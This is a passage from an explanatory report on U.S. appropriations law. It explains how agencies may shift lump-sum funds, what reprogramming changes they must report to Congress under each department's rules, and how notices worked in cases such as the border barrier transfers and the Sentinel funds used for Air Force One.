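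| "... of which not to exceed $30,000,000 shall be for research" | Spend no more than $30 million on Research |
| "... in the amounts specified in the table" | Follow the table's division, as if the act contained it |

The fiscal 2026 acts have a general clause that resembles the last of these, but it only gives the explanatory statement the same effect, for allocating funds and carrying out the act, "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference". House and Senate negotiators used to issue such joint statements after formal conferences. They now often settle appropriations informally, so the clause gives the statements issued after informal talks the same status.

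That status was not binding, as the LTV Aerospace case had shown, so the better reading is that the clause alone does not bind an agency to any figure in the tables. Congress uses more direct language when it wants an amount to be mandatory. The best argument for a stronger reading is that Congress specifically mentioned the allocation of funds, and presumably meant the words to do something. But the words are useful even if they aren't binding, because they show agencies which document contains the final agreement when the House and Senate committees may have published conflicting reports earlier.

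In March 2025 Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, Public Law 119-4, instead of new regular appropriations acts for fiscal 2025. It extended most accounts at about their 2024 levels and under the conditions in the 2024 acts, with many exceptions. Congress published no new explanatory statement to divide the lump sums, but it required agencies to send it spending plans within 45 days. The 2024 tables were an obvious guide to what Congress intended, but an agency that departed from them would not necessarily have violated the 2025 law. Whether a 2025 amount was binding depends on the language for that program.

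### A lump sum is not permission to stop spending

Two GAO decisions about fiscal 2025, both issued on October 7, 2026, show how far an agency's discretion goes. The first concerned the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a part of the Department of Health and Human Services that funds research on making medical care better and safer. In 2025 the department announced a reorganization and laid off the employees who administered AHRQ's grants. AHRQ then awarded fewer grants.

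Medical research organizations sued to make AHRQ release the money. They said it had needed help from Food and Drug Administration employees to pay for research it had already approved, according to Roll Call. The administration answered that no statute required AHRQ to issue grants or review every application, and that its appropriations were a lump sum.

GAO accepted part of this reasoning in *Department of Health and Human Services*, B-337872. A lump sum gives an agency significant discretion over which programs to fund, and a committee report limits that discretion only if the appropriation incorporates the report's directions by reference. But the agency can't use this discretion to withhold the money altogether. If it doesn't want to spend the money on one permitted purpose, it must prudently spend it on another.

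The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the President withhold appropriated money only in limited circumstances, and the President must report the withholding to Congress in a special message. The department had sent no message about AHRQ. GAO found that the department had violated the act, and rejected the possibility that the delay was merely a side effect of running the program.

The second decision, GAO's *U.S. Department of Education*, concerned grants that help low-income parents attend college by paying for child care on campus. The Education Department did not invite new applications in fiscal 2025. GAO found that the department did not have to spend any of its higher education lump sum on these grants, because the program was discretionary and no language for that year made the committee's figure binding. The department only had to spend the lump sum on something the appropriation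 allowed. Public data showed that it had committed money to the grants at about the usual rate and in an amount consistent with the committee's direction, so GAO found no violation.

Together, the decisions mean that an agency could legally end a discretionary program and spend all its money on another program funded by the same lump sum. It would break the law if it ended the program and left the money unspent.

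Bagenstos recounts that GAO had drawn a similar distinction over military aid to Ukraine in 2019. Congress had appropriated some Defense Department money specifically for Ukraine, and GAO found that the administration broke the law by withholding it for policy reasons. The State Department had a broader fund for foreign militaries that Congress had not reserved for Ukraine. GAO accepted a delay in spending that money because the administration was free to decide whether Ukraine should get any of it.

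Even a clear GAO decision may not change what an agency does. After GAO findings against the first Trump administration, OMB's general counsel reminded other agencies that GAO is part of the legislative branch and that its legal interpretations do not bind the executive branch.

Congress has also tried to prevent a repeat of the AHRQ cuts. It gave the agency $345 million for fiscal 2026, 6.4 percent less than the year before, instead of accepting the reorganization, according to Roll Call's *Nobody answers* (2026). For the first time, the funding law also directed the department to support the staffing levels "necessary to fulfill its statutory" responsibilities. This directive is stronger than the staffing recommendations that the immigration service was free to ignore, because it is in the law. But the law sets no number, so the department can still argue about how many people are necessary.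 As of April 2026, observers had seen no sign that AHRQ was hiring to comply.

### Why agencies usually followed the tables anyway

For most of the period since 1975, the legal rule was a poor guide to what agencies did. Louis Fisher, a specialist on Congress's control of spending, had already explained why in *Presidential Spending Discretion and Congressional Controls* (*Law and Contemporary Problems*, 1972). His example was the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear programs and received a lump sum of $1.9 billion. In theory the commission could have spent the money on almost anything within its broad mission, but it had what Fisher called "a moral understanding" with the appropriations subcommittees that it would follow its own budget estimates, as Congress and the committee reports had changed them.

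The agency's budget justification was therefore part of an informal bargain. The subcommittees could leave the law broad because they had seen a detailed plan and expected the agency to keep to it. For a long time, this bargain gave agencies a strong incentive to do roughly what they had described, which is one reason the justifications are useful to outside readers.

If an agency ignored the committees, the committees could use the next year's act to cut the program in question, cut another that the administration cared about more, or add a binding restriction. Agencies therefore generally sought the approval of committee leaders before making a significant reprogramming. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot veto executive decisions without passing a law, so the committees lost the legal power to refuse. Agencies kept seeking their approval because the committees still controlled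 the next year's budget.

Many of the people who write the reports expect agencies to obey them. In a survey of congressional staff that Bagenstos cites, 32 percent said that the purpose of an appropriations committee report is essentially to legislate, by directing where the money goes. These instructions have political force, but the staff had chosen not to put them in the law.

### Does the bargain still work?

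The best argument for broad discretion is that Congress can't predict what an agency will need. Thomas Jefferson favored narrow appropriations, but as President he soon concluded that they were impractical. If a ferry sank in March, the Harbor Safety Office might need to shift money from Research to Inspections that week. If the table were binding, it might have to wait for a new law. Rigid amounts can also cause waste, since one program may have money it no longer needs while another runs short.

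Congress can still control a particular use of money by writing it into the act, as it did with the Clinch River reactor. The Supreme Court described the ability to adapt to changing circumstances as "the very point" of a lump sum, so a court that enforced the tables would be taking away a choice that Congress deliberately gave the agency.

Bagenstos, a law professor who served as general counsel of OMB and of the Department of Health and Human Services under President Biden, agrees that this arrangement made sense while Congress actively supervised it. Judges did not need to intervene because the appropriations committees would punish an agency that abused its freedom. The justices relied on this check in *Lincoln* when they noted that ignoring Congress's expectations might expose an agency to "grave political consequences".

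Bagenstos argues that this check is now breaking down. The second Trump administration has withheld appropriated money on a massive scale and has removed or sidelined executive branch officials who would have objected. GAO has repeatedly found violations, but the appropriations committees have mostly responded with slightly more specific language in new acts. If Congress has stopped punishing agencies for ignoring its wishes, the main reason for leaving lump sums to their discretion no longer applies.

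Most of this evidence is about money that the administration refused to spend, so it doesn't prove that agencies have stopped following the tables when they do spend. The Education Department still followed them in at least one program. It kept funding campus child care at the level the committee wanted, although the law did not require it to.

But withheld money is relatively easy to find. It remains as an unspent balance in the SF 133 reports, and the grantees who expected it complain. Moving staff within one program leaves no such balance. If Congress does little about withheld money, it is unlikely to do more about a reallocation it can't see.

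Bagenstos would rather have Congress reclaim its power than have judges take over. Many spending disputes injure no one specifically enough to let them sue, and courts are not well suited to conflicts that the two branches need to settle by compromise. To reclaim power over choices inside a lump sum, Congress would have to learn about them while it still had time to object. It knew about the Indian Children's Program only because officials kept describing it in hearings, since its appropriations acts never mentioned it.

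## Which changes must an agency report to Congress?

No general law lists the mid-year changes that agencies must report. Congress writes the rules into each appropriations act, so they vary by department and can change each year. They are usually in a section near the end that applies to every agency the act funds. Riccard and Fiorentino give the Department of Homeland Security's clause for fiscal 2023 as an example. The fiscal 2026 version is section 503 of *Public Law 119–86*, enacted on April 30, 2026.

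### The Homeland Security clause

Section 503 works by making money unavailable. The department may not spend funds through a reprogramming that does any of five things, unless it notifies the House and Senate Appropriations Committees at least 30 days in advance:

1. It creates or eliminates a PPA, or adds money to one that Congress has refused to fund or has restricted.
2. It contracts out work that federal employees do now, or new work that the President's budget proposed to give them.
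3. It increases a PPA's funding by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less.
4. It cuts a PPA's funding, or the number of personnel, by 10 percent or more.
5. It results from general savings on personnel and changes the funding levels that Congress approved for PPAs.

The five triggers have the same wording as in 2023, except that the second refers to a different year's President's budget. The notice period has increased from 15 days to 30, which gives committee staff more time to ask questions and object.

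The clause covers money from the 2026 act, earlier appropriations acts and fees. It doesn't clearly cover money from other kinds of law. That matters in 2026 because the act's table sets the amounts for Immigration and Customs Enforcement and border security operations at zero, and Congress had already given the department large sums for immigration enforcement in a 2025 budget reconciliation law, Public Law 119-21. The department could argue that a reconciliation law is not an appropriations act, so section 503 does not apply to that money.

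### The arithmetic

Let B be a PPA's budget before any changes. The department must give notice of an increase if

increase > the lesser of $5 million and 0.10 × B.

The two limits are equal when B is $50 million. The percentage limit applies to smaller PPAs and the fixed limit to larger ones. For cuts, the only limit is 0.10 × B.

| PPA's budget | Largest increase without notice | Smallest cut that requires notice |
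|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $70 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| $600 million | $5 million | $60 million |

A $600 million PPA can lose almost $60 million before the test for cuts applies, while the limit on increases is less than 1 percent of its budget. But reprogrammed money has to go to other PPAs in the same account, and each has its own limit on increases. To take $59 million out of the large PPA without notice, the department would have to spread the money across at least twelve others.

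If the Harbor Safety Office followed the Homeland Security rules and moved $5 million from Research ($30 million) to Inspections ($70 million), Inspections would gain exactly $5 million, which does not exceed the limit. But Research would lose 17 percent of its budget, so the office would have to give notice. The most it could move from Research to Inspections without notice is just under $3 million.

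The personnel test applies only to reductions. If 400 inspectors work on the Inspections PPA, the office must give notice before a reprogramming that cuts 40 of them, but not before one that adds 40.

### Changes that need notice whatever they cost

The department must give notice when it creates or eliminates a program of any size, even if it is closing one that costs $200,000. Under subsection (d) of section 503 of the 2026 act, the department cannot use a reprogramming, even with notice, to create a PPA that Congress did not approve when it considered the act, "including any new function or requirement within any program, project, or activity".

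The clause about new functions is unusual because it applies within a single PPA. If the Harbor Safety Office started using its Inspections money to inspect fishing boats, which it had never done before, it would probably be adding a new function, even though the total for Inspections would stay the same. Moving inspectors from cargo ships to ferries probably would not count, because the office already inspects both. The act doesn't define "function", so the agency makes the first judgment about what counts as a new one.

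Subsection (d) also bars reprogramming that raises or lowers funding for grant programs. It requires the department to send its first notice of a change by June 15, unless extraordinary circumstances imminently threaten life or property. Because the act became law so late in the year, the deadline left 46 days for notices under it.

Contracting out is the trigger most likely to apply when an agency replaces employees with purchased services. This is easy to determine if the office dismisses its inspectors and hires a company to do the same inspections, but harder if the office buys software and has fewer inspectors use it. The office could call the software a tool for its own staff, while a committee could say that the supplier now performs part of the inspection. The clause does not specify how much of a function must move outside the government to count as contracting out.

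The trigger for personnel savings applies only if the savings change the funding levels of PPAs. If the office saves money on inspectors' pay and spends it elsewhere within Inspections, no funding level changes, so the trigger doesn't apply.

Section 507 of the act can reveal purchases that stay within a PPA. Except in emergencies, the department must notify the committees at least three business days before it awards a contract worth more than $2 million or a grant worth more than $1 million. A $6 million contract for inspection software would require a notice. But the notice only has to give the amount, the type of contract, the account and the year of the appropriation, so the committees might not learn that the software would replace inspectors.

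### How other departments' rules differ

Public Law 119-74, which took effect in January 2026, set tighter limits for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, NASA and the National Science Foundation. These agencies must report an increase of more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less.

The table below compares four sets of rules. The Labor-HHS-Education column covers the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education. It uses section 514 of the fiscal 2024 act, whose terms also governed fiscal 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* reports that Congress funded these departments for fiscal 2026 in Division B of Public Law 119-75. Any 2026 change has to be checked against that text. The Defense column gives the fiscal 2025 limits.

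| | Homeland Security (2026) | Commerce-Justice-Science (2026) | Labor-HHS-Education (2024) | Defense (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in a PPA | Over $5 million or 10%, whichever is less | Over $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less | Over $500,000 or 10%, whichever is less | Over $15 million between broad budget activities; for procurement and research lines, over $15 million or 20%, whichever is less |
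| Cut in a PPA | 10% | 5% | 10% | Same limits as for increases |
| Cut in personnel | 10% | 5% | 10% | No such trigger |
| Reorganization | Not in the clause, but a separate section restricts it | Yes, including relocating employees and renaming offices | Yes, including relocating employees and renaming offices | No such trigger |
| Advance warning | 30 days | 30 days | Consultation 15 days ahead, written notice 10 days ahead | Approval before the move |
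| Notice or approval | Notice | Notice | Consultation and notice | Prompt notice by law; approval by agreement |

Under the Commerce-Justice-Science rules, the Harbor Safety Office could move up to $500,000 between Research and Inspections without notice, about a sixth of what the Homeland Security rules would allow.

The differences in the non-dollar triggers may matter more. An agency under the Commerce-Justice-Science act must give notice before a reprogramming that "relocates an office or employees" or that "reorganizes or renames offices, programs, or activities". Renaming a program costs almost nothing, but it can prevent outsiders from following the program from one year's budget to the next. If the Harbor Safety Office moved its inspectors from cargo terminals to ferry docks, it would arguably be relocating employees. Of all these clauses, the relocation clause comes closest to requiring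 notice of the ferry change, but the office could reply that it moved people and no funds, so there was no reprogramming.

The Commerce-Justice-Science rule on savings is also broader than Homeland Security's. It covers savings that would change "existing programs, projects, or activities as approved by Congress", not just their funding levels. An agency that used saved wages to run a program differently might have to report the change, even if the program's budget stayed the same.

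Homeland Security's clause doesn't mention reorganization because Section 513 of the same act covers it. That section bars the department from reorganizing under the secretary's general power to do so unless Congress explicitly authorizes it. There is an exception for moving the functions of the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office.

Some agencies have extra rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination, may not begin any workforce restructuring until it has notified the committees. Before buying a computer system whose failure could do moderate or serious harm, Commerce, Justice, NASA and the National Science Foundation must review the supply-chain risks, and the head of the agency must report to the committees that the purchase is in the national interest. The committees can therefore learn about some important purchases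 that are too small to meet a spending threshold.

### Defense reprogramming

The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has the most elaborate system. It also uses "reprogramming" more broadly than other agencies do, to include transfers between accounts. The department's *Execution Flexibilities for the Department of Defense Appropriations* sets out its rules for fiscal 2025.

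The system uses three forms. The DD 1414 sets the baseline, the amount each program has after Congress acts. The DD 1415 requests or records an individual change. The DD 1416 is a regular report of changes to each program's funding, including those too small to need a DD 1415.

The Department of War sends a prior-approval action to the defense committees before it moves the money. The form for one such action, *RC Personnel*, lists four reasons for requesting approval: the action uses general or special transfer authority, exceeds a threshold, affects an item of special interest to Congress, or begins something new. Its columns show the amount Congress provided, the amount after earlier changes, the new change, and the revised total.

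The department also uses a form for an internal action, but processes it without waiting for the committees' approval. Many internal actions carry out a plan that Congress already knows about or move money to the account that should pay a bill. In one fiscal 2026 action, the Department of War moved $4.26 million from its counter-drug account to the Army to pay for the Army Corps of Engineers' oversight of the termination of 13 border barrier contracts.

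An internal action can change the purpose of funds, so a reader who skips these actions as bookkeeping may miss such a change. In July 2026, the Department of War (2026) used one to put $23.8 million into classified programs and stated that the action changed the purpose for which Congress had originally provided the funds.

A below-threshold action needs no advance approval. The department may move up to $15 million between budget activities in its personnel and operations accounts. A budget activity is a very broad category, such as "Operating Forces". Procurement and research have much narrower budget lines, and the limit for each line is $15 million or 20 percent, whichever is less. A $30 million research line can gain up to $6 million, and a line of $75 million or more can gain up to $15 million.

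Even below the size threshold, an action must not change the purpose of the funds or Congress's intent, begin a new program, end a procurement or development project, or affect an item that Congress has marked as special. Congress gives some of the detailed guidance in committee reports. For example, *House Report 119-162*, on the fiscal 2026 defense bill, has separate instructions for operation and maintenance accounts and for Special Operations Command.

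The department relies mostly on general transfer authority to move money between accounts for unforeseen, higher-priority military needs. Congress limited this authority to $8.0 billion in fiscal 2025 and barred the department from using it for anything Congress had refused to fund. Transfers among the military personnel accounts did not count toward the limit, but some moves within a single account did. For example, Congress sets the amount for each shipbuilding program in the act itself, so the Navy needs transfer authority to move money from one program to another.

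The department can't use general transfer authority until it has sent Congress the DD 1414, unless the secretary certifies an emergency.

### What a change is measured against

Applying a 10 percent limit requires a definition of a PPA and a starting dollar amount for each one. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which accompanies the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill, defines a PPA broadly as any item with a dollar amount in an appropriations act, in a House or Senate committee report on that act, or in the final explanatory statement. The definition comes from the rules for automatic budget cuts under a 1985 law, but the committee tells agencies to use it in their operating plans too.

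Under this definition, a committee can create a PPA by listing a separate amount in its report. Suppose a report gave the Harbor Safety Office $50 million for cargo inspections and $20 million for ferry inspections, instead of $70 million for Inspections. Moving $10 million from cargo to ferry inspections would then be a reprogramming between two PPAs. It would cut funding for cargo inspections by 20 percent and raise funding for ferry inspections by 50 percent, and the office would have to notify Congress under any of the three civilian clauses in the table. If the report listed only the $70 million total, the office could make the same change without advance notice.

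The Senate committee wants each agency to submit an operating plan within 45 days of the appropriations act's enactment, showing at least the funding for every program, project, and activity (PPA). The committee describes this as a longstanding requirement.

When a budget is enacted late, the baseline is also set late. Public Law 119-75 became law on February 3, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A plan due 45 days later would have been due on March 20, when the fiscal year was almost half over. Because the agency writes the plan, it may already have made some changes and included them in the baseline.

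Congress treats NASA's spending plan as a reprogramming, so NASA must follow the notice procedure for the plan itself and again for any later change large enough to meet a threshold. As introduced in January 2026, *H.R. 6938* (2026) also required the head of each Commerce-Justice-Science agency to sign its spending plan, so that a named official would be responsible for the starting figures.

Homeland Security has a separate baseline for staffing. Its chief financial officer must send the committees a monthly report on staffing and on obligations for each PPA, and the first report is the baseline for the 10 percent test. If the first report under the 2026 act covered April, it was due by May 30. It would not include employees who had left since October, so their departures would not count toward the 10 percent. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) kept this arrangement in its draft for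 fiscal 2027.

A continuing resolution like the one for fiscal 2025 keeps the earlier act's notice clause in effect unless the resolution makes an exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*. Agencies must then apply the clause's thresholds to an old breakdown of the money or to one they write themselves.

### Do small changes add up?

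Suppose the Harbor Safety Office moves $2 million from Research to Inspections in January and another $2 million in April. Each move takes less than 7 percent of Research's $30 million, but together they take 13 percent. Under the Homeland Security rules, the office must report the second move only if it has to add the two together.

The Defense Department does have to add them up. It calculates the net change to each budget line, so if it adds $4 million to a line and later removes $5 million, it has used $1 million of its authority. This stops the department from dividing a large increase into small ones, but it also lets a line gain $10 million for one project and later lose $10 million from another without using any authority.

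The civilian clauses do not mention adding reprogrammings together. The best argument against adding them is that the clauses restrict "a reprogramming", which suggests that each decision counts separately. On that reading, though, the office could move $2 million out of Research every month, taking $24 million of its $30 million in a year without giving notice, which would make the thresholds almost pointless.

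The better reading is that agencies must compare each PPA's new total with its baseline. Committees would have little reason to ask for a fixed baseline if every change started a new count. The NASA provision supports this reading because it applies to later changes to "an amount established in that spending plan". Still, the text does not rule out the other reading, so an agency that wanted to avoid notice could defend it. At Homeland Security, the committees could detect repeated changes anyway by comparing the monthly reports.

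### Does a shift between object classes count?

GAO's glossary counts a shift between object classes, such as travel and equipment, as reprogramming, while Riccard and Fiorentino treat a shift within a single program, project, or activity (PPA) as ordinary agency discretion. For many shifts, this disagreement doesn't affect whether the agency must notify Congress, because neither the Homeland Security nor the Commerce-Justice-Science list of triggers mentions object classes. The Harbor Safety Office could move money from travel to equipment within Inspections without giving notice, even if the amounts were large.

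The definition matters when the shift also affects staff. Suppose the office dismisses 50 of its 400 inspectors, who cost $120,000 each, and spends the $6 million on a software contract within Inspections. The PPA's total stays at $70 million, but the office has lost 12.5 percent of its inspectors. Under GAO's definition, this is a reprogramming that cuts personnel by more than 10 percent, so the office must give notice. Under Riccard and Fiorentino's approach, the office could say it hasn't reprogrammed anything and that the personnel test therefore doesn't apply.

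GAO's definition fits the clauses better. When an agency contracts out its employees' work, it usually keeps the same program and changes only how it pays for the work. A rule about contracting out would miss most cases if it applied only to money moved between PPAs. Homeland Security's ban on new functions "within" a PPA also makes sense only if reprogramming can happen inside one.

### Why committees can demand notice but not approval

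The difference between notice and approval comes from *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but a statute allowed either house of Congress to cancel the suspension, and the House of Representatives did so in 1975. The Supreme Court held that the House had exercised legislative power because its resolution changed Chadha's legal rights. Congress can exercise such power only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President.

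If one house can't overrule the executive branch by itself, a committee of that house can't either. A law that lets an agency move money only if a committee approves therefore has the same flaw as the law in *Chadha*.

Both houses passed section 503's notice requirement, and the President signed it. The department can meet the requirement by sending the committees a letter. They may object during the 30 days, but the department can legally go ahead when the period ends, if it meets the act's other conditions. If the department sends no notice, the money is not available for the change, and spending it could violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. GAO applied this reasoning in 2014, when it found that the Defense Department had violated the Antideficiency Act by transferring five Guantánamo detainees without the 30 days'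 notice that an appropriations act required.

Committees have kept some of their power to approve changes by bargaining for it. In 1984 President Reagan signed an act that let NASA exceed certain spending limits with the approval of the appropriations committees, but he indicated that his administration would not treat the approval requirement as binding. The House committee responded that it would remove both the requirement and NASA's permission to exceed the limits. NASA would then have needed a new law whenever a project cost more than expected. Its administrator, James Beggs, offered to seek the committees' approval informally instead.

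Defense transfers depend on a similar arrangement. The law only requires the Defense Department to notify Congress promptly after a transfer, but the department and the congressional committees have an understanding that it will ask the committees first. No court can enforce that understanding, and the department disregarded it in 2019 to move money for a border wall.

The Senate committee's 2027 statement directs agencies to consult the committee, a step between notice and approval, at least four weeks before they announce any action on a program covered by a directive in the statement. This instruction has no dollar threshold, so it could cover changes that the notice clause misses. But it is in the statement, not the bill, and because the four weeks count back from a public announcement, it sets no deadline for an agency that never announces a change.

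## How well have notices recorded what agencies did?

A notice rule helps Congress only if the agency sends the notice and explains the change in it. Agencies fell short of this in different ways in five cases since 2018, ranging from a $339,000 planning contract to almost $10 billion for border barriers. These cases can't show how often notices fail, because the only known cases are those in which an auditor, a reporter or a member of Congress noticed something.

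### The Agriculture Department's move to Kansas City

On August 9, 2018, the Department of Agriculture announced that most jobs at two of its research agencies would leave the Washington area. One was the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), and the other was the Economic Research Service (ERS). The same day, the department wrote to the House and Senate agriculture appropriations subcommittees that it would use money from the 2018 appropriations act to hire private help to find new sites.

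The Department of Agriculture signed the planning contract on October 22, three weeks into the next fiscal year, for $339,310.60. Each agency transferred half the cost, $169,655.30, to the Office of the Secretary. The 2018 act required 30 days' notice before the department used a transfer to relocate an office or its employees. GAO's *Department of Agriculture—Application of Statutory Notification Requirement* (2023), file number B-334306, found that the August letter gave proper notice for only one of the two transfers.

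The two halves came from different appropriations. NIFA paid from a $6 million sum for relocation and renovation with no expiration date, so a notice about that money was still valid in October. ERS paid from a continuing resolution that Congress passed about 50 days after the letter. The resolution kept the notice rule in force, but the department sent no new notice, so it violated both the rule and the Antideficiency Act.

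The department had argued that Congress had included some version of the rule in its appropriations acts for 23 consecutive years, so a notice sent under one act should remain valid under the next. GAO answered that such a "blanket" notice would hinder Congress's oversight of the money it provides.

The committees knew about the move but had not received a formal statement about one sum of $169,655.30. The decision is still important because it shows that GAO reads these clauses strictly, requiring a notice to match the particular money as well as the plan. But it came too late to affect anything. Three members of Congress asked for it in May 2022, and GAO issued it in August 2023, more than four years after the department had chosen the Kansas City region.

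### The border barrier

In the border barrier case, Congress received notices of the transfers, but the Defense Department did not ask the committees for approval first, even though its own rules required it to.

*DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities* (McGarry, 2020), written for the Congressional Research Service, traces how the Department of Defense moved the money. In March and May 2019, the department moved a total of $2.5 billion under section 284 of Title 10, which lets it support other agencies' work against drug trafficking. It moved another $3.6 billion under a separate emergency power. On February 13, 2020, it used section 284 again to move $3.8 billion from weapons purchases to an Army account so that the Army Corps of Engineers could build barriers and roads along the Mexican border.

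The section 284 transfers met the department's criteria for prior approval because they used general transfer authority and exceeded the size thresholds. Officials argued that the defense appropriations act and other laws already gave them the power to move the money. They did not regard the approval requirement as legally binding, and after *Chadha* they were probably right. Opponents sued over whether those laws gave officials that power.

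The department normally labels each action by type, such as "prior approval" or "internal", but it labeled the border transfers simply "reprogramming action". McGarry counted 2,233 completed actions from fiscal 1999 through 2019, excluding below-threshold ones. The department had labeled 581 of them, about a quarter, as prior approval and 1,168 as internal. Only two were labeled just "reprogramming action", and both were for the border.

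An attentive reader could have guessed from the label that something unusual had happened. The titles were less helpful, because the department called the actions "Support for DHS Counter-Drug Activity" without mentioning a barrier.

These notices are still the best record of where money went among the five cases. The department posted the forms on its public website, and McGarry calculated from them that the 2020 transfer alone used 63 percent of that year's limit on general and special transfers.

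Congress responded by tightening the rule that the department had ignored. For fiscal 2020 it kept the $6 billion limit on transfers, but told the department to seek approval before moving more than $10 million into or out of most budget lines, down from $20 million for procurement and $15 million for operation and maintenance. Less than two months after the act became law, the department moved the $3.8 billion without seeking approval.

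The Department of Defense still submits some transfers for prior approval, including $447.2 million in 2025 for counter-drug support on the southwest border.

### Immigration detention in 2025

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that detains and deports immigrants, outspent its budget in fiscal 2025. Congress had funded 41,500 detention beds, but ICE had about 55,000 by mid-June and was paying for more than 60,000 by early July.

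Homeland Security sent the appropriations committees two notices. In the first, on April 30, it proposed transferring $312.5 million to ICE's detention account from Customs and Border Protection and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends government networks and critical infrastructure. The second, sent on June 13 under section 503, covered $430.9 million of changes across the department, including $211.6 million more for ICE.

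These figures are public because Senator Christopher Murphy, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the department, published the replies. Murphy (2025) complained in May that the department had not given committee staff enough detail about how CISA would cope with losing almost $144 million. In a second letter in July, Murphy (2025) objected that the money would also come from disaster relief and from "surplus" funds left by closing two offices that handled detainees' complaints and civil rights.

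Murphy opposes the administration's immigration policy, and the letters are one side's account of whether the spending was justified. But the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee also complained, calling ICE's actions in fiscal 2025 "especially egregious" in a report that The Independent quoted. Murphy blamed the Trump administration, which took over in January 2025, while the committee said ICE began to exceed its budget shortly after the fiscal year started in October 2024, when President Biden was still in office.

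The notices reached Congress after ICE had committed itself to the extra spending. In early February, OMB had approved an unusual apportionment that let ICE spend $485 million above its funded level. The first notice came almost three months later, when ICE was already holding more people than it had money for. The committees could object, but ICE would then have had to release or move detainees, find the money elsewhere, or run out of money. Section 503 doesn't require an agency to give notice when it starts spending at a rate that will make a later transfer hard to refuse.

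By the time Murphy wrote the second letter, Congress had given the department more than $165 billion in the 2025 reconciliation law, including $45 billion for detention. Murphy asked why ICE still needed the transfer. Readers could not use the published budget tables to help answer that question until the following spring.

### The Sentinel money and the president's plane

In 2025 Qatar gave the United States a Boeing 747 for use as Air Force One, and the Air Force had to refit it with secure communications and missile defenses. The Air Force was also replacing the country's land-based nuclear missiles through the Sentinel program, which was 81 percent over its original cost estimate.

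That summer, *What will it cost to renovate the 'free' Air Force One?* (Sanger and Schmitt, 2025) reported in The New York Times that the Defense Department had notified Congress of a $934 million transfer out of Sentinel. According to the article, the notice identified the destination only as a classified project.

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink made the link to the plane at a Senate hearing on June 26. He testified that Sentinel had money in fiscal 2024 that it did not need, "and that's what was used to fund" the presidential aircraft (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said that Sentinel was fully funded and that the change would not delay it, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force uses leftover ICBM funds to revamp Qatar plane* (2025).

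Meink did not say how much money had moved. Earlier in June he had estimated that the refit would cost less than $400 million, and The Washington Times reported that the Air Force would take $400 million from Sentinel. But his estimate was for the cost of the refit, which may not equal the amount taken from Sentinel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Excess' Nuclear Missile Funds Used to Modify Trump's New Air Force One*, which covered the same hearing, described that amount as unclear.

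The evidence for each part of the story is therefore different.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| $934 million left Sentinel for a classified project | The notice, as reporters described it |
| Some Sentinel money paid for work on the jet | Meink's public testimony |
| The refit would cost less than $400 million | Meink's estimate, which some engineers doubted |
| The $934 million included money for the jet | Inference by congressional budget staff, supported by what Air Force officials said privately |
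| All of the $934 million went to the jet | Nobody has shown this |

In August, Warren (2025) and five other Democrats in Congress asked the Air Force whether any of the $934 million had gone or would go to the jet. The Air Force had already declined to discuss the cost with reporters, saying it was classified. When the contractor finished the plane in the summer of 2026, senators were still asking for the total cost.

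Other defense notices describe classified spending just as briefly. In a request signed in February 2025, the Department of Defense (2025) sought to add $50 million for "a classified effort" and promised further details "under separate cover". The same form attributes a cut of less than $2 million in modifications to the C-17 cargo plane to a named cockpit display that cost less than expected. In another notice, from 2026, the department moved $111.5 million, partly to begin something new, and explained only that the details were classified.

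Some members of Congress and their staff can read the classified papers, so a notice that is useless to the public may still inform the committees. In the case of Sentinel, it evidently did not inform everyone who needed to know, since budget staff had to infer where the money had probably gone.

Unclassified notices can be vague too. On June 29, 2026, the department submitted a 47-page request to move money from a long list of weapons and technology programs, mostly to cover personnel costs. The department attributed those costs to "emergent mobilization and training requirements", according to Breaking Defense (2026), but did not specify how much the war then under way had added to operating costs. Like the classified requests, this one gave more detail about which programs would lose money than about what the money was for.

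### Paying the troops during the 2025 shutdown

Congress normally funds military pay one year at a time. It passed no defense appropriations act or continuing resolution for fiscal 2026 before October 1, 2025, so the Defense Department had no current account from which to pay the troops on October 15. Congress also passed no special law to cover military pay in 2025, although it had passed one before the 2013 shutdown, as the Congressional Research Service's *Armed Forces Compensation During a Lapse in Appropriations* (2025) recounts.

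On October 11, President Trump told the Defense Secretary to use "all available funds" to pay the troops and said officials had found the money, without saying where (Trump 2025, *Statement on the Lapse in Federal Government Appropriations*). The troops received their pay on October 15. Bertuca (2025), in *Pentagon transfers $8B in R&D funds to pay troops amid government shutdown*, reported that day that the department was drawing on $8 billion of research and development funds. Other press reports put the cost of the first payday at about $6.5 billion.

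Congressional staff told Bertuca that the department had not sent them an above-threshold reprogramming request. It was unclear which research programs would lose money. The White House did send Congress a memo on October 17, two days after the payday, but the memo defended the president's power to move the money. Axios' *W.H. cites George Washington for Trump paying troops without Congress* (2025) reports that the memo cited examples from the Whiskey Rebellion of 1794 to the creation of the Peace Corps in 1961. Later that month, the department still had not identified the research programs, according to news reports cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here's How the Pentagon Could Keep Paying Troops During the Shutdown*.

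The department charged the troops' pay directly to its research accounts, which Congress had made available for two years. Many people called this a transfer, but Kogan (2025) explains in *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military* why a transfer would not have worked. Transferred money takes on the conditions of the account that receives it. The 2025 military pay accounts had expired on September 30, so any money moved into them would have been unusable, and Congress had not yet created 2026 accounts.

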